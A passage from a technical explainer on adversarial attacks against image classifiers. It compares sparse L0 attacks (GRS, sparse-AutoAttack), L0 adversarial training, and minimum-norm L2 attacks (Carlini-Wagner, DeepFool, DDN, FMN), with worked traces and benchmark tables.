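2. Draw $q$ unchanged pixels to add, favouring those with high $\Phi_i$, and $q$ changed pixels to remove, favouring those with low $\kappa_j$. Skip any pixel proposed since the last accepted change.
3. For each added pixel, set every channel to 1 if its gradient entry is negative and to 0 otherwise.
4. Run the model and compute the new margin and gradient.
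5. If the margin fell, keep the new set. Otherwise, return to the previous one. Stop if the model is wrong, and go back to line 2 if it isn't.

As in Sparse-RS, $q$ shrinks during the run. If too few unused pixels are left for a draw, the attack clears its record of recent proposals. When the margin is 0.5 or more, the attack uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss instead of the margin, but it always uses the margin to decide whether to keep a change.

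A temperature $T$ controls how closely the draws follow the scores. GRS rescales the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws each pixel with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is its rescaled score. For removals, it reverses the sign of $\kappa_j$ before rescaling. A pixel four standard deviations above the mean is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as a pixel at the mean when $T=4$, the setting for additions, and 55 times as likely when $T=1$, the setting for removals.

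The higher temperature matters on ImageNet, where a few pixels have extreme scores. On three of the robust models, even $T=2$ restricts the choice to roughly two of the 50,126 available pixels. In a test on two of those models, lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1 raised the share of images still classified correctly from 7.4 to 13.0 percent on one and from 7.8 to 11.0 percent on the other.

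### How GRS compares with sparse-AutoAttack

The preprint tested GRS on five ImageNet models and in 13 CIFAR-10 configurations (twelve models, one of them at two budgets). The budgets were 5 and 10 pixels for the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 20 for the other CIFAR-10 models and 50 for ImageNet. Each attack ran for 10,000 iterations. The test images were separate from those used to choose the settings. The table shows some of the results, with the better of the two Sparse-PGD versions for each model.

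| Model | Pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wang, L-infinity-trained | 20 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag, L2-trained | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
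| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

Across the 18 settings, GRS was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble in eight, not significantly different in nine and significantly weaker in one. It uses three units per iteration instead of up to seven. On CIFAR-10, it took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 527 to 699 seconds for running all three of the ensemble's attacks in full.

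The one loss was on Sehwag's L2-trained model. An earlier version of GRS that ran for 23,000 steps, using almost the same amount of computation as the ensemble, still left 5.6 percent accuracy there, compared with the ensemble's 4.7. In additional tests with other ImageNet budgets, GRS also lost on the ordinary ResNet-50 at 100 pixels, leaving 0.9 percent accuracy compared with 0.3. Like every gradient-based attack, GRS can't run on a model whose gradients are unavailable.

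GRS and sparse-AutoAttack also fail on different images. Over all the CIFAR-10 configurations, GRS broke 455 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed, and sparse-AutoAttack broke 263 that GRS missed. On sAT, accuracy was 34.8 percent under GRS, 35.2 percent under sparse-AutoAttack, and 31.9 percent under the two together. An evaluator who can run both should do so, because neither figure alone is close to a final measurement of L0 robustness.

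These comparisons all come from one recent preprint, whose code had not yet been released when it appeared. Its tuning also calls for some caution, because three of the settings came from comparing nine variants on two ImageNet models. But the gains were similar on new images and extended to the other ImageNet models.

### Which parts of GRS matter

The ablation removed one feature of the attack at a time. Accepting every candidate instead of only improvements had by far the largest effect, raising the share of images that survived GRS by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points on five CIFAR-10 configurations and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet. In an earlier version of GRS, replacing the sign-based colours with random ones raised it by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels uniformly raised it by 0.5 to 1.3. Removing every use of the gradient raised it by 1.3 to 5.9 points. Removing the rule against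 repeated proposals raised it by 4.0 points on sTRADES and 1.1 to 2.0 on three robust ImageNet models, but made almost no difference elsewhere.

The preprint argues that Sparse-PGD fails because it accepts every step, and cites the large effect of GRS's acceptance rule as support. The same results show that this explanation is incomplete. On Sehwag's L2-trained model, GRS without its acceptance rule left 24.4 percent accuracy, while Sparse-PGD left only 5.8 percent. Accepting every step badly weakens an attack that makes random proposals, but does much less harm to one that follows an informative gradient and keeps its scores from step to step. It seriously weakens Sparse-PGD when the gradient is misleading, as on sAT and sTRADES.

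The result on sTRADES is also hard to explain. The gradient ranks single pixels the wrong way round and is no better than chance for choosing their colours, yet GRS left accuracy 3.4 points lower than Sparse-RS did, and the ablation confirms that the gradient-based choices helped. The preprint doesn't settle whether the gradient becomes more useful at other stages of the search or tests of single changes miss whatever makes it useful.

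### Training against L0 attacks

Developers also need better attacks, because adversarial training requires adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. Croce and Hein trained an early L0-robust model on examples from PGD0. Against CornerSearch with a budget of 10 pixels, it kept 46.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.8 percent for a model trained against L2 attacks. Zhong and Liu later found that models trained on PGD0 examples are not very robust to stronger sparse attacks, and they trained against 20 steps of Sparse-PGD instead.

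Running twenty attack steps on every batch of training images takes a lot of computation, but under L0, cutting them to one is much riskier than the weaker attack alone would suggest. When Zhong and colleagues tested this with sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels, accuracy fell from 61.7 to 31.0 percent for sTRADES and from 36.2 to 0.0 percent for sAT, whose collapse is a case of catastrophic overfitting.

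Earlier research had traced this kind of overfitting under L2 and L-infinity to perturbations of the wrong size. To test that explanation for L0, Zhong and colleagues multiplied the one-step perturbations by factors between 0 and 1. For a model trained with a budget of 20 pixels, accuracy never fell below 69 percent, although sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to zero by choosing other pixels. The training attack had picked the wrong pixels, and rescaling the perturbation couldn't correct that. At full strength, accuracy was 90.4 percent, higher than the 77.5 percent on clean images, which suggests that the model had learned to use the perturbation as a clue to the correct class.

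Zhong and colleagues connect the problem to a rugged loss surface. The surface here shows how the training loss varies with the model's weights, not with the pixels of an image. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be two settings of the weights, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ the most damaging perturbations for each. If the model's scores are smooth, the gradient of the adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ with respect to the weights satisfies

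$$\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) - \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)\| \ \leq\ A\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + B\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + C$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on how smooth the scores are. The first term vanishes as the two settings come together, but the second may not, because a tiny change in the weights can move the most damaging perturbation to entirely different pixels. Turning one set of 120 pixels from black to white and turning a separate set of 120 white gives two perturbations with an L2 distance of about 27. Two perturbations within the usual CIFAR-10 budgets are at most 1 apart under L2 and about 3.5 apart under L-infinity. The gradient that guides training can therefore jump much further under L0.

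This is only an upper bound, so Zhong and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss surface. They found it was greater for L0 training than for L1, L2 or L-infinity training, even when the L0 attack could change only a single pixel. Rugged surfaces and overfitting also appeared together in 20-step training, which normally stops each attack as soon as it fools the model. Without this early stopping, the overfitting returned and the gradients became much larger.

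Their remedy smooths the loss in two ways. Soft labels, which spread some probability over the other classes, reduce how sharply the loss can change. A weighted average of the losses on clean and perturbed images reduces the jumps in the loss's gradient. The weighted average alone achieved only 2.6 percent robust accuracy, and one method of producing soft labels achieved 29.3 percent. The best combination, which also added random noise to the training images, reached 63.0 percent in 50 minutes of training, compared with 65.5 percent in 5 hours and 22 minutes for the best 20-step model.

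These accuracies come from sparse-AutoAttack. GRS reduced the accuracy of the related sTRADES model by another 3.3 points, so the one-step model's 63.0 percent may be too high by a similar amount.

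## How does the decoupled direction and norm attack find a small L2 perturbation?

The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that causes an error, whereas PGD looks for an error within a budget the attacker fixes in advance. DDN handles the perturbation's direction and length separately. It uses the gradient of the loss to determine the direction, and it shortens the perturbation slightly after every success and lengthens it slightly after every failure. Rony and colleagues designed DDN as a faster replacement for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which controls the length with a penalty.

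### Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack

In its untargeted form, Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + C\,\max\big(m(x',y),\ -\kappa\big)$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image, $m$ is the margin and $C$ is the weight on misclassification. The constant $\kappa$ sets how negative the attack should make the margin. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term disappears once the model is wrong, and from then on the attack only shortens the perturbation.

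The attack stays inside the image box without clipping. It writes each pixel value as

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

and searches over $w_i$, which can be any real number. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every $w_i$ gives a valid pixel value. The search starts from $w_i = \text{arctanh}(2x_i - 1)$, which reproduces the original image. (Rony and colleagues print $\text{arctanh}(x_i)$, which would turn a value of 0.5 into 0.75.) A small change in $w_i$ moves the pixel value by $2x'_i(1-x'_i)$ times as much, so a value of 0.01 moves about 25 times more slowly than a value of 0.5.

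The difficulty is choosing $C$. Suppose the decision boundary is straight and lies at a distance $r^*$, and the margin falls by $s$ per unit of distance towards it. At distance $r$, before the boundary, the objective is

$$r^2 + Cs(r^* - r)$$

This has its minimum at $r = Cs/2$, so the attack reaches the boundary only if $C \geq 2r^*/s$. With $r^* = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the threshold is 1. At $C = 0.5$ the attack settles at a distance of 0.25, halfway to the boundary, and the model still classifies the input correctly. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 lowers the threshold to 0.01 without changing any of its predictions.

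Above the threshold, the exact minimum is at the boundary for every $C$. But gradient descent's steps are imprecise, and a larger $C$ makes it overshoot the boundary further at each crossing. The attacker therefore wants a weight just large enough to cause an error, and that weight differs between images. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best $C$ ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. Attacks on adversarially trained models often needed larger weights, as the formula would suggest for models whose boundaries are further away.

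Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the weight $C$ separately on each image. It runs a full optimisation with one value of $C$, raises $C$ if the run failed or lowers it if the run succeeded, and starts again. Their recommended settings allow nine values of $C$ and up to 10,000 iterations for each.

### DeepFool

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016, has no weight to tune. It estimates how far away each wrong class would be if the model's scores were linear. Let $m_c = f_y - f_c$ be the correct class's lead over class $c$. The estimated L2 distance to an error in favour of $c$ is $m_c / \|\nabla m_c\|_2$. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest estimate and moves just far enough to remove its deficit:

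$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \frac{m_c}{\|\nabla m_c\|_2^2}\,\nabla m_c$$

This step lands on the boundary in a linear model but usually not in a network, so DeepFool recomputes the estimates at the new point and repeats until the model misclassifies the input.

Stopping there is quick, but the attack then can't shorten the perturbation. In the earlier two-input example, the margin was $0.55 - 2\delta_1 - 0.5\delta_2 + 4\delta_1\delta_2$. DeepFool's first step reaches $(0.259, 0.065)$, where the margin is still 0.067, and its second reaches $(0.294, 0.054)$, where the model is wrong. This perturbation has length 0.299, but the nearest misclassified point, at about $(0.259, -0.062)$, is 0.266 from the start.

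### The DDN algorithm

DDN keeps running after it finds an error. The attacker chooses the number of steps, a starting radius $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a rate $\gamma$ of 0.05, and sets $\delta$ to zero. Each step then does the following:

1. Classify $x+\delta$ and compute the gradient $g$ of the cross-entropy loss there.
2. Take a normalised gradient step, $v = \delta + \alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$.
3. Multiply the radius $\varepsilon$ by $1-\gamma$ if the model was wrong at $x+\delta$, and by $1+\gamma$ if it was right.
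4. Rescale $v$ to length $\varepsilon$, which places it on the sphere of that radius.
5. Clip $x+v$ to the image box and round it to 8-bit values. Its difference from $x$ is the new $\delta$.
6. If the model is wrong at the new $x+\delta$ and $\delta$ is shorter than the best perturbation so far, store it.

At the end, the attack returns the stored perturbation. The step size $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve. A targeted attack moves against the gradient of the target class's loss and succeeds only when the model predicts the target class.

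The radius depends only on the predicted class, not on the value of the loss. This avoids a problem with penalty methods, where cross-entropy can outweigh the length term because it has no upper limit. The size of the gradient doesn't matter either, because the attack normalises it.

Rony and colleagues give two different starting points for each step. In their explanation and drawing, the step starts from the rescaled perturbation, as in the list above. In their pseudocode, the attack computes the gradient at the rescaled point but adds the step to a running total that it never rescales.

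The two versions turn the perturbation at very different speeds. The step sizes in a 100-step run add up to about 50, so if the gradients roughly agree, the running total grows to a length of around 50. The last step of 0.01 can then turn it by only about a hundredth of a degree, whereas the same step could turn a rescaled perturbation of length 0.15 by nearly 4 degrees. The difference is even greater earlier in the run, because $\alpha$ stays above 0.15 for about three quarters of the steps, and a step longer than the perturbation largely replaces the old direction with the new gradient. Reimplementing DDN from the pseudocode therefore produces an attack that responds much more slowly to late changes in the gradient.

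### A trace on a straight boundary

Suppose a model with two inputs is wrong whenever $\delta_1$ exceeds 0.5, and ignore the image box and rounding. The loss gradient then always points along the first coordinate. Starting from zero, DDN would find the right direction in one step and then only have to adjust the radius. So that the direction also has to change, suppose DDN has already reached $(0.6, 0.8)$, which causes an error but is twice as long as necessary. The table uses a constant step size of 0.2 and starts each step from the rescaled perturbation.

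| Step | Radius | Perturbation | Model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | $(0.600,\ 0.800)$ | yes |
| 1 | 0.950 | $(0.672,\ 0.672)$ | yes |
| 2 | 0.903 | $(0.715,\ 0.551)$ | yes |
| 4 | 0.815 | $(0.736,\ 0.348)$ | yes |
| 8 | 0.663 | $(0.653,\ 0.115)$ | yes |
| 13 | 0.513 | $(0.513,\ 0.021)$ | yes |
| 14 | 0.488 | $(0.488,\ 0.014)$ | no |
| 15 | 0.512 | $(0.512,\ 0.011)$ | yes |
| 16 | 0.486 | $(0.486,\ 0.007)$ | no |
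| 33 | 0.501 | $(0.501,\ 0.000)$ | yes |

If the direction had stayed at $(0.6, 0.8)$, the model's answer would have become correct again when the radius shrank to 0.833. Because the attack changes direction as it shrinks the radius, it can reach a radius of almost 0.5. If it used the running total from the pseudocode, the second coordinate would still be 25 percent of the first after 13 steps, compared with 4 percent here.

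From step 13 onwards the attack alternates between the two sides of the boundary. A rise followed by a fall multiplies the radius by

$$(1+\gamma)(1-\gamma) = 1-\gamma^2 = 0.9975$$

so the successful perturbations get 0.25 percent shorter every two steps. By step 33 the best one is 0.13 percent longer than the minimum. Step 35 falls just short of the boundary, at 0.499, after which the radius has to rise again and the attack makes another pass.

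### Why the radius changes by 5 percent

Rony and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by considering the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, which moves one colour value by 1/255 and has an L2 size of 1/255. Because the attack rounds, it doesn't have to reach that size exactly. A change of slightly less than 1.5/255 also rounds to one step. If every one of $K$ steps shrinks the radius, the attack can get that low when

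$$\varepsilon_0(1-\gamma)^K < \frac{1.5}{255} \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma > 1 - \Big(\frac{1.5}{255\,\varepsilon_0}\Big)^{1/K}$$

For a starting radius $\varepsilon_0$ of 1 and 100 steps, this gives $\gamma > 0.0501$, which they round to 0.05. With that value, the attack falls slightly short, though three more steps would be enough. The first step always raises the radius, because the model classifies the original image correctly, so the smallest radius the attack can reach in 100 steps is about 1.67/255.

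Few images are that close to an error, so it is more useful to know how long the radius takes to shrink to an ordinary size. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the smallest perturbation typically has an L2 size of about 0.15. Since $0.95^{37} \approx 0.150$, shrinking the radius from 1 to that size takes 37 reductions of 5 percent, more than a third of a 100-step run. When the attack first crosses the boundary, its best perturbation may still be about 5 percent too long. Each pair of steps removes 0.25 percent, so removing the excess takes up to 41 more steps. The two phases together can take about 80 of the 100 steps, assuming the direction is right throughout.

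Longer runs could use a smaller $\gamma$, which would allow finer adjustments near the boundary. The same formula gives 0.017 for 300 steps and 0.005 for 1,000, but Rony and colleagues used 0.05 for every run length.

### Results on ordinary models

They ran the untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives results for the full version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, DeepFool with up to 100 iterations, and DDN with 100 and 1,000 steps.

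| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean L2 | Median L2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 1.396 | 1.412 | 857 s |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.969 | 2.291 | not given |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 | 100% | 1.456 | 1.451 | 1.5 s |
| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 1.424 | 1.434 | 15 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.154 | 0.145 | 1,793 s |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 0.150 | not given |
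| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 | 100% | 0.150 | 0.133 | 4.7 s |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 0.148 | 0.132 | 48 s |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 | 35.5 hours |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 | not given |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 | 10 minutes |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 0.362 | 0.319 | 99 minutes |

On CIFAR-10, DDN found slightly smaller perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's attack in about 1/380 of the time. On MNIST, DDN's perturbations were 4 percent larger than that attack's after 100 steps and 2 percent larger after 1,000. When limited to 100 iterations, Carlini and Wagner's attack did worse than DDN on all three datasets, even though Rony and colleagues tuned its learning rate and weight for each dataset and kept DDN's settings fixed. On ImageNet, the mean L2 norm of its perturbations was then 0.986, more than twice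 DDN's.

DDN's advantage on CIFAR-10 disappears when the attack is targeted. Averaged over all nine wrong classes, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had a mean length of 0.280, compared with 0.293 for 100 steps of DDN and 0.287 for 1,000. But DDN is more reliable in short targeted runs. When each image's target was the class hardest to reach, 100 steps of DDN succeeded on every MNIST image, while 100 iterations of Carlini and Wagner's attack with a fixed weight succeeded on 31.7 percent.

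The ImageNet comparison with DeepFool depends on which average we use. The mean covers only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on difficult images looks better than it should. The median covers all 1,000 images and counts each failure as a perturbation the size of the distance from the original image to a uniform grey one. DeepFool's median perturbation was a sixth smaller than that of DDN with 1,000 steps, even though DeepFool failed on some images.

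Rounding may explain part of this. Rony and colleagues describe rounding to 8-bit values only for DDN. Their ImageNet network takes images with 268,203 values. If the original image also has 8-bit values, each changed value in a rounded perturbation moves by at least 1/255, so a perturbation of length 0.319 can change at most about 6,600 of them. An attack that doesn't round can spread a length of 0.266 evenly over all the values, moving each by about an eighth of a step, and rounding to the nearest step would erase that perturbation. If the images from DeepFool and from Carlini and Wagner's attack were unrounded, those attacks were solving an easier problem than DDN.

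Rony and colleagues also entered these methods in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers had no access to the target models' weights. They came first in untargeted attacks and third in both targeted attacks and robust models. They suggest that adversarially trained substitute networks can make black-box attacks effective.

### Training on nearby adversarial examples

An attack that takes 100 steps is fast enough to use in adversarial training. Rony and colleagues ran DDN on each batch of training images and minimised the loss on the perturbed images alone. They limited the perturbations to an L2 size of 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. They shortened any longer perturbation to the limit, where the model might still classify the image correctly.

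The training method of Mądry and colleagues looks for the highest loss within the budget, whereas DDN looks for the nearest misclassified image. The perturbed image is therefore usually just past the decision boundary, with the correct class and one wrong class almost equally probable. Images closer to the boundary get smaller perturbations. Training on these perturbed images is meant to push the boundary gradually away from the originals. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of the worst-case formulation, but point out that PGD only approximates the worst case.

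By the calculation for PGD training, 100 attack steps make each batch take about 101 times as much computation as in ordinary training. To save time on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the network on ordinary images for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and used DDN only for the last 30.

They then attacked each model with DDN, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. The table shows the share of images still classified correctly at several L2 budgets.

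| Dataset and budget | Ordinary model | Mądry model | DDN-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |

The DDN-trained models were also more accurate on unperturbed images, with 89.0 percent on CIFAR-10 compared with 87.3 percent for the Mądry model. Their robustness extended to an attack they had not trained on. At the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 67.9 percent under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 68.0 percent under DDN. On MNIST, some of the perturbations needed to fool the DDN-trained model changed the digit itself, for example from a 0 to a 6.

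The comparison with the Mądry models is less informative than it looks, because those models were very probably trained against L-infinity perturbations. Rony and colleagues downloaded them from the Mądry group's public page and don't give the norm used in training. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training within 8/255 leaves out many of the perturbations in an L2 ball of radius 0.5, whereas the DDN-trained model was trained on L2 perturbations up to twice the test budget.

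If so, the 11.5-point gap at 0.5 reflects both the training method and the choice to train for the norm used in the test. The CIFAR-10 networks also differ in architecture and training schedule. The paper doesn't include a model of the same architecture trained with L2 PGD at the same limit, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the training method. Its results show that training on DDN's examples produces substantial L2 robustness, but not that the nearest error is a better training example than the worst one.

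### Local minima

DDN uses the sphere to control a perturbation's length, but it still has to follow the gradient to find the right direction. Rony and colleagues describe the search as settling where the boundary only touches the sphere. The gradient there points straight outwards, so the step no longer turns the perturbation. The nearest error on a smooth boundary always has this property, but errors much further away can have it too.

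Suppose a model with two inputs has three classes. The correct class leads class A by $5 - 10\delta_1$ and class B by $12 - 40\delta_2$. Making the model predict A requires a perturbation of length 0.5, while making it predict B requires only 0.3. But B starts so far behind that it has almost no probability, so the cross-entropy gradient at the original image is about 270 times as large in the first coordinate as in the second. DDN therefore moves towards A, finds an error, and shrinks the perturbation to about $(0.5, 0)$. Its direction then stops changing, although the perturbation is two thirds longer than necessary.

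DeepFool would get this case right in one step, because it compares $5/10$ with $12/40$ and chooses B. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes to choose from, this could be another reason for DeepFool's lower median.

DDN does miss smaller perturbations, as the combined results on the models in the training experiments show. On an ordinary Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, its mean perturbation after 1,000 steps was 0.143, compared with 0.134 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.128 for the best of the three attacks on each image. DDN did better than Carlini and Wagner's attack on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. On the Mądry model for MNIST, DDN's mean was 1.84, compared with 1.69 for the best of the three attacks on each image.

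DeepFool's errors were much larger. It left the ordinary Wide ResNet with 38.3 percent accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, while the other two attacks left it with 0.2 percent or less. An evaluator should therefore run more than one attack and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. Running DDN again with the same settings doesn't help, because it starts from the unperturbed image and makes no random choices.

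### Misleading gradients

Like PGD, DDN has no direction to follow when rounding makes the gradient exactly zero. If the gradient is nonzero but points the wrong way, DDN keeps failing and raises the radius by 5 percent each time.

After 83 failures in a row from a starting radius of 1, the radius exceeds $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, the largest possible L2 distance between two CIFAR-10 images. Long before that, most perturbations are large enough to damage the image, and the model is likely to make some mistake. DDN can therefore succeed on every image even when its gradients are nearly useless. A high success rate does not rule out gradient masking, which makes the reported perturbations too large.

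### A fixed rate of change

Liu and Cao, in *Self-adaptive Norm Update for Faster Gradient-based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, argue that keeping $\gamma$ constant slows DDN down, because a 5 percent change is too small far from the boundary and makes the attack jump back and forth close to it. Their version compares the model's predictions at the last two perturbations. If both were wrong or both were right, the attack hasn't crossed the boundary and $\gamma$ grows by a factor of $1+\beta$. If only one was right, $\gamma$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\beta$. The value of $\beta$ declines during the run, and setting it to zero gives ordinary DDN if $\gamma$ starts at 0.05.

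The table gives the mean L2 size of untargeted perturbations on CIFAR-10.

| Steps | DDN | Adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1900 | 0.1679 |
| 70 | 0.1709 | 0.1669 |
| 100 | 0.1676 | 0.1662 |
| 1,000 | 0.1655 | 0.1655 |

DDN does poorly at 50 steps largely because its radius shrinks too slowly. After one increase and 49 reductions, the radius is still 0.085, so DDN can't find the smallest perturbation for any image less than that distance from a misclassification, and it has few steps left to refine the others. By 1,000 steps, the advantage over DDN has disappeared on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and is under 1 percent on ImageNet.

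Liu and Cao started $\gamma$ at 0.4 on MNIST, 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet, while DDN kept it at 0.05 throughout. They didn't test DDN with a larger constant rate or a smaller starting radius, so some of the gain may come from the faster start rather than the adaptation. The saving is still useful in training, where a CIFAR-10 model took 36.1 hours with 80 adaptive steps, compared with 44.2 hours with 100 steps of DDN, and had similar robustness.

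The fixed rate also makes short runs sensitive to the starting radius. DDN starts at a radius of 1 by default in Foolbox, an attack library, but at 8/255 in SecML-Torch's *secmlt.adv.evasion* package. 8/255 is a common L-infinity budget but a very small L2 radius, and the radius needs 57 increases to grow from there to 0.5. A 50-step run with that default would fail on every image whose smallest adversarial perturbation is longer than about 0.36, while 50 steps from a radius of 1 could succeed on many of them.

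## How do later attacks adapt the radius in other norms?

DDN shortens the perturbation after a success and lengthens it after a failure. This rule doesn't depend on the L2 norm, but to use it under another norm, an attacker needs a projection onto a ball of changing size and a sensible initial radius. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN, 2021) has both for L1, L2 and L-infinity, and uses a variant of the rule for L0.

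### The FMN algorithm

FMN starts from the original image, with $\delta = 0$. Let $\delta^*$ be the smallest successful perturbation so far. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, each step does the following:

1. Compute the margin $m$ at $x+\delta$ and its gradient $g$. If the model is wrong and $\delta$ is smaller than $\delta^*$, store it as the new $\delta^*$.
2. Update the radius:

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \begin{cases} \|\delta\|_p + m/\|g\|_q & \text{if the model has been right at every step} \\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is right now but was wrong earlier} \\ \min\big((1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon,\ \|\delta^*\|_p\big) & \text{if it is wrong now} \end{cases}$$

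3. Take a gradient step of L2 length $\alpha$, which gives $\delta - \alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$.
4. Project the result onto the norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and clip it to the image box.

Here $\|g\|_q$ is the dual norm of the gradient. The first case adds the perturbation's current size to the estimated remaining distance.

The earlier model with two inputs has the margin $0.55 - 2\delta_1 - 0.5\delta_2 + 4\delta_1\delta_2$, whose gradient at the original input is $(-2, -0.5)$. The gradient's L1, L2 and L-infinity norms are 2.5, 2.06 and 2, so the first radius is $0.55/2.5 = 0.22$ under L-infinity, $0.55/2.06 = 0.267$ under L2 and $0.55/2 = 0.275$ under L1. The table shows the steps of the L2 attack with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.05 and $\alpha$ at 0.3.

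| Step | Radius | Perturbation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.267 | $(0.259,\ 0.065)$ | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.304 | $(0.303,\ -0.013)$ | −0.066 |
| 3 | 0.288 | $(0.283,\ -0.054)$ | −0.051 |
| 4 | 0.274 | $(0.267,\ -0.064)$ | −0.019 |
| 5 | 0.260 | $(0.253,\ -0.062)$ | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.273 | $(0.266,\ -0.063)$ | −0.017 |

The first radius is slightly too small for the direction the attack has chosen. The second estimate increases it by the remaining margin divided by the new gradient norm, $0.067/1.82 = 0.037$, and the model misclassifies the input for the first time. After that, the radius changes by 5 percent per step. After six steps, the best perturbation is less than 3 percent longer than the minimum of 0.266, whereas DeepFool stopped at 0.299.

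### How FMN differs from DDN

| | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy | margin |
| First radius | 1 for every image | estimated for each image |
| Rate of change $\gamma$ | constant, 0.05 | starts at 0.05 and decays |
| Radius after a success | 5 percent smaller | smaller by $\gamma$, and never above the best size so far |
| Projection | onto the sphere | onto the ball |
| Rounding to 8-bit values | yes | no |

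Estimating the first radius can save most of the 37 steps DDN typically needs to shrink its radius to the right size on an undefended CIFAR-10 model.

The estimate may also be far too large, for example when the gradient is unusually flat at the original image. FMN recovers from this because it projects onto the ball, which leaves any perturbation shorter than the radius unchanged. The perturbation therefore grows by at most $\alpha$ per step until the model makes an error, and the radius then drops directly to the perturbation's length. DDN would have stretched the perturbation to the full radius.

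The rate $\gamma$ decays along a cosine curve from $\gamma_0 = 0.05$ to a final value $\gamma_K$ close to zero:

$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \frac{\gamma_0 - \gamma_K}{2}\Big(1 + \cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\Big)$$

where $k$ is the current step and $K$ the total. The rate is about 2.5 percent halfway through the run and 0.1 percent after nine tenths of it, so the radius settles close to the boundary instead of jumping across it by 5 percent each time. The price is less room for late corrections. In the second half of a 100-step run, the decaying rate can shrink the radius by only about 36 percent, while DDN's constant rate could shrink it by 92 percent. An attack that finds a much better direction late in the run may not have time to use it.

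### Whole-number radii

Under L0, the radius is the number of changed entries. L0 has no dual norm, so FMN can't estimate the first radius from the gradient. Instead, it starts with a tiny radius and increases it.

A percentage change also fails for small counts. Five percent more than 10 entries is 10.5, which rounds down to 10, and the radius would never move. FMN therefore changes it by at least one:

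$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max\big(\varepsilon + 1,\ \lfloor (1+\gamma)\varepsilon \rfloor\big) & \text{if the model is right} \\ \min\big(\varepsilon - 1,\ \lfloor (1-\gamma)\varepsilon \rfloor,\ \|\delta^*\|_0\big) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

At $\gamma = 0.05$, the radius grows by one entry per step until it reaches 40, when it starts to grow by two. Going from 1 to 40 takes 39 failures in a row, so a short run against a model that resists sparse attacks can spend much of its time reaching a useful radius.

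FMN keeps no record of the entries that the L0 projection rejects, so it can get stuck in the same way as PGD0.

### Results for FMN

Rony also worked on a later attack, ALMA, which balances perturbation size and misclassification without using a radius. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) compares ALMA with DDN and FMN on four MNIST models, three CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models. For each dataset, one model was trained normally and the others were trained for robustness. The table gives the L2 results as geometric means over the models.

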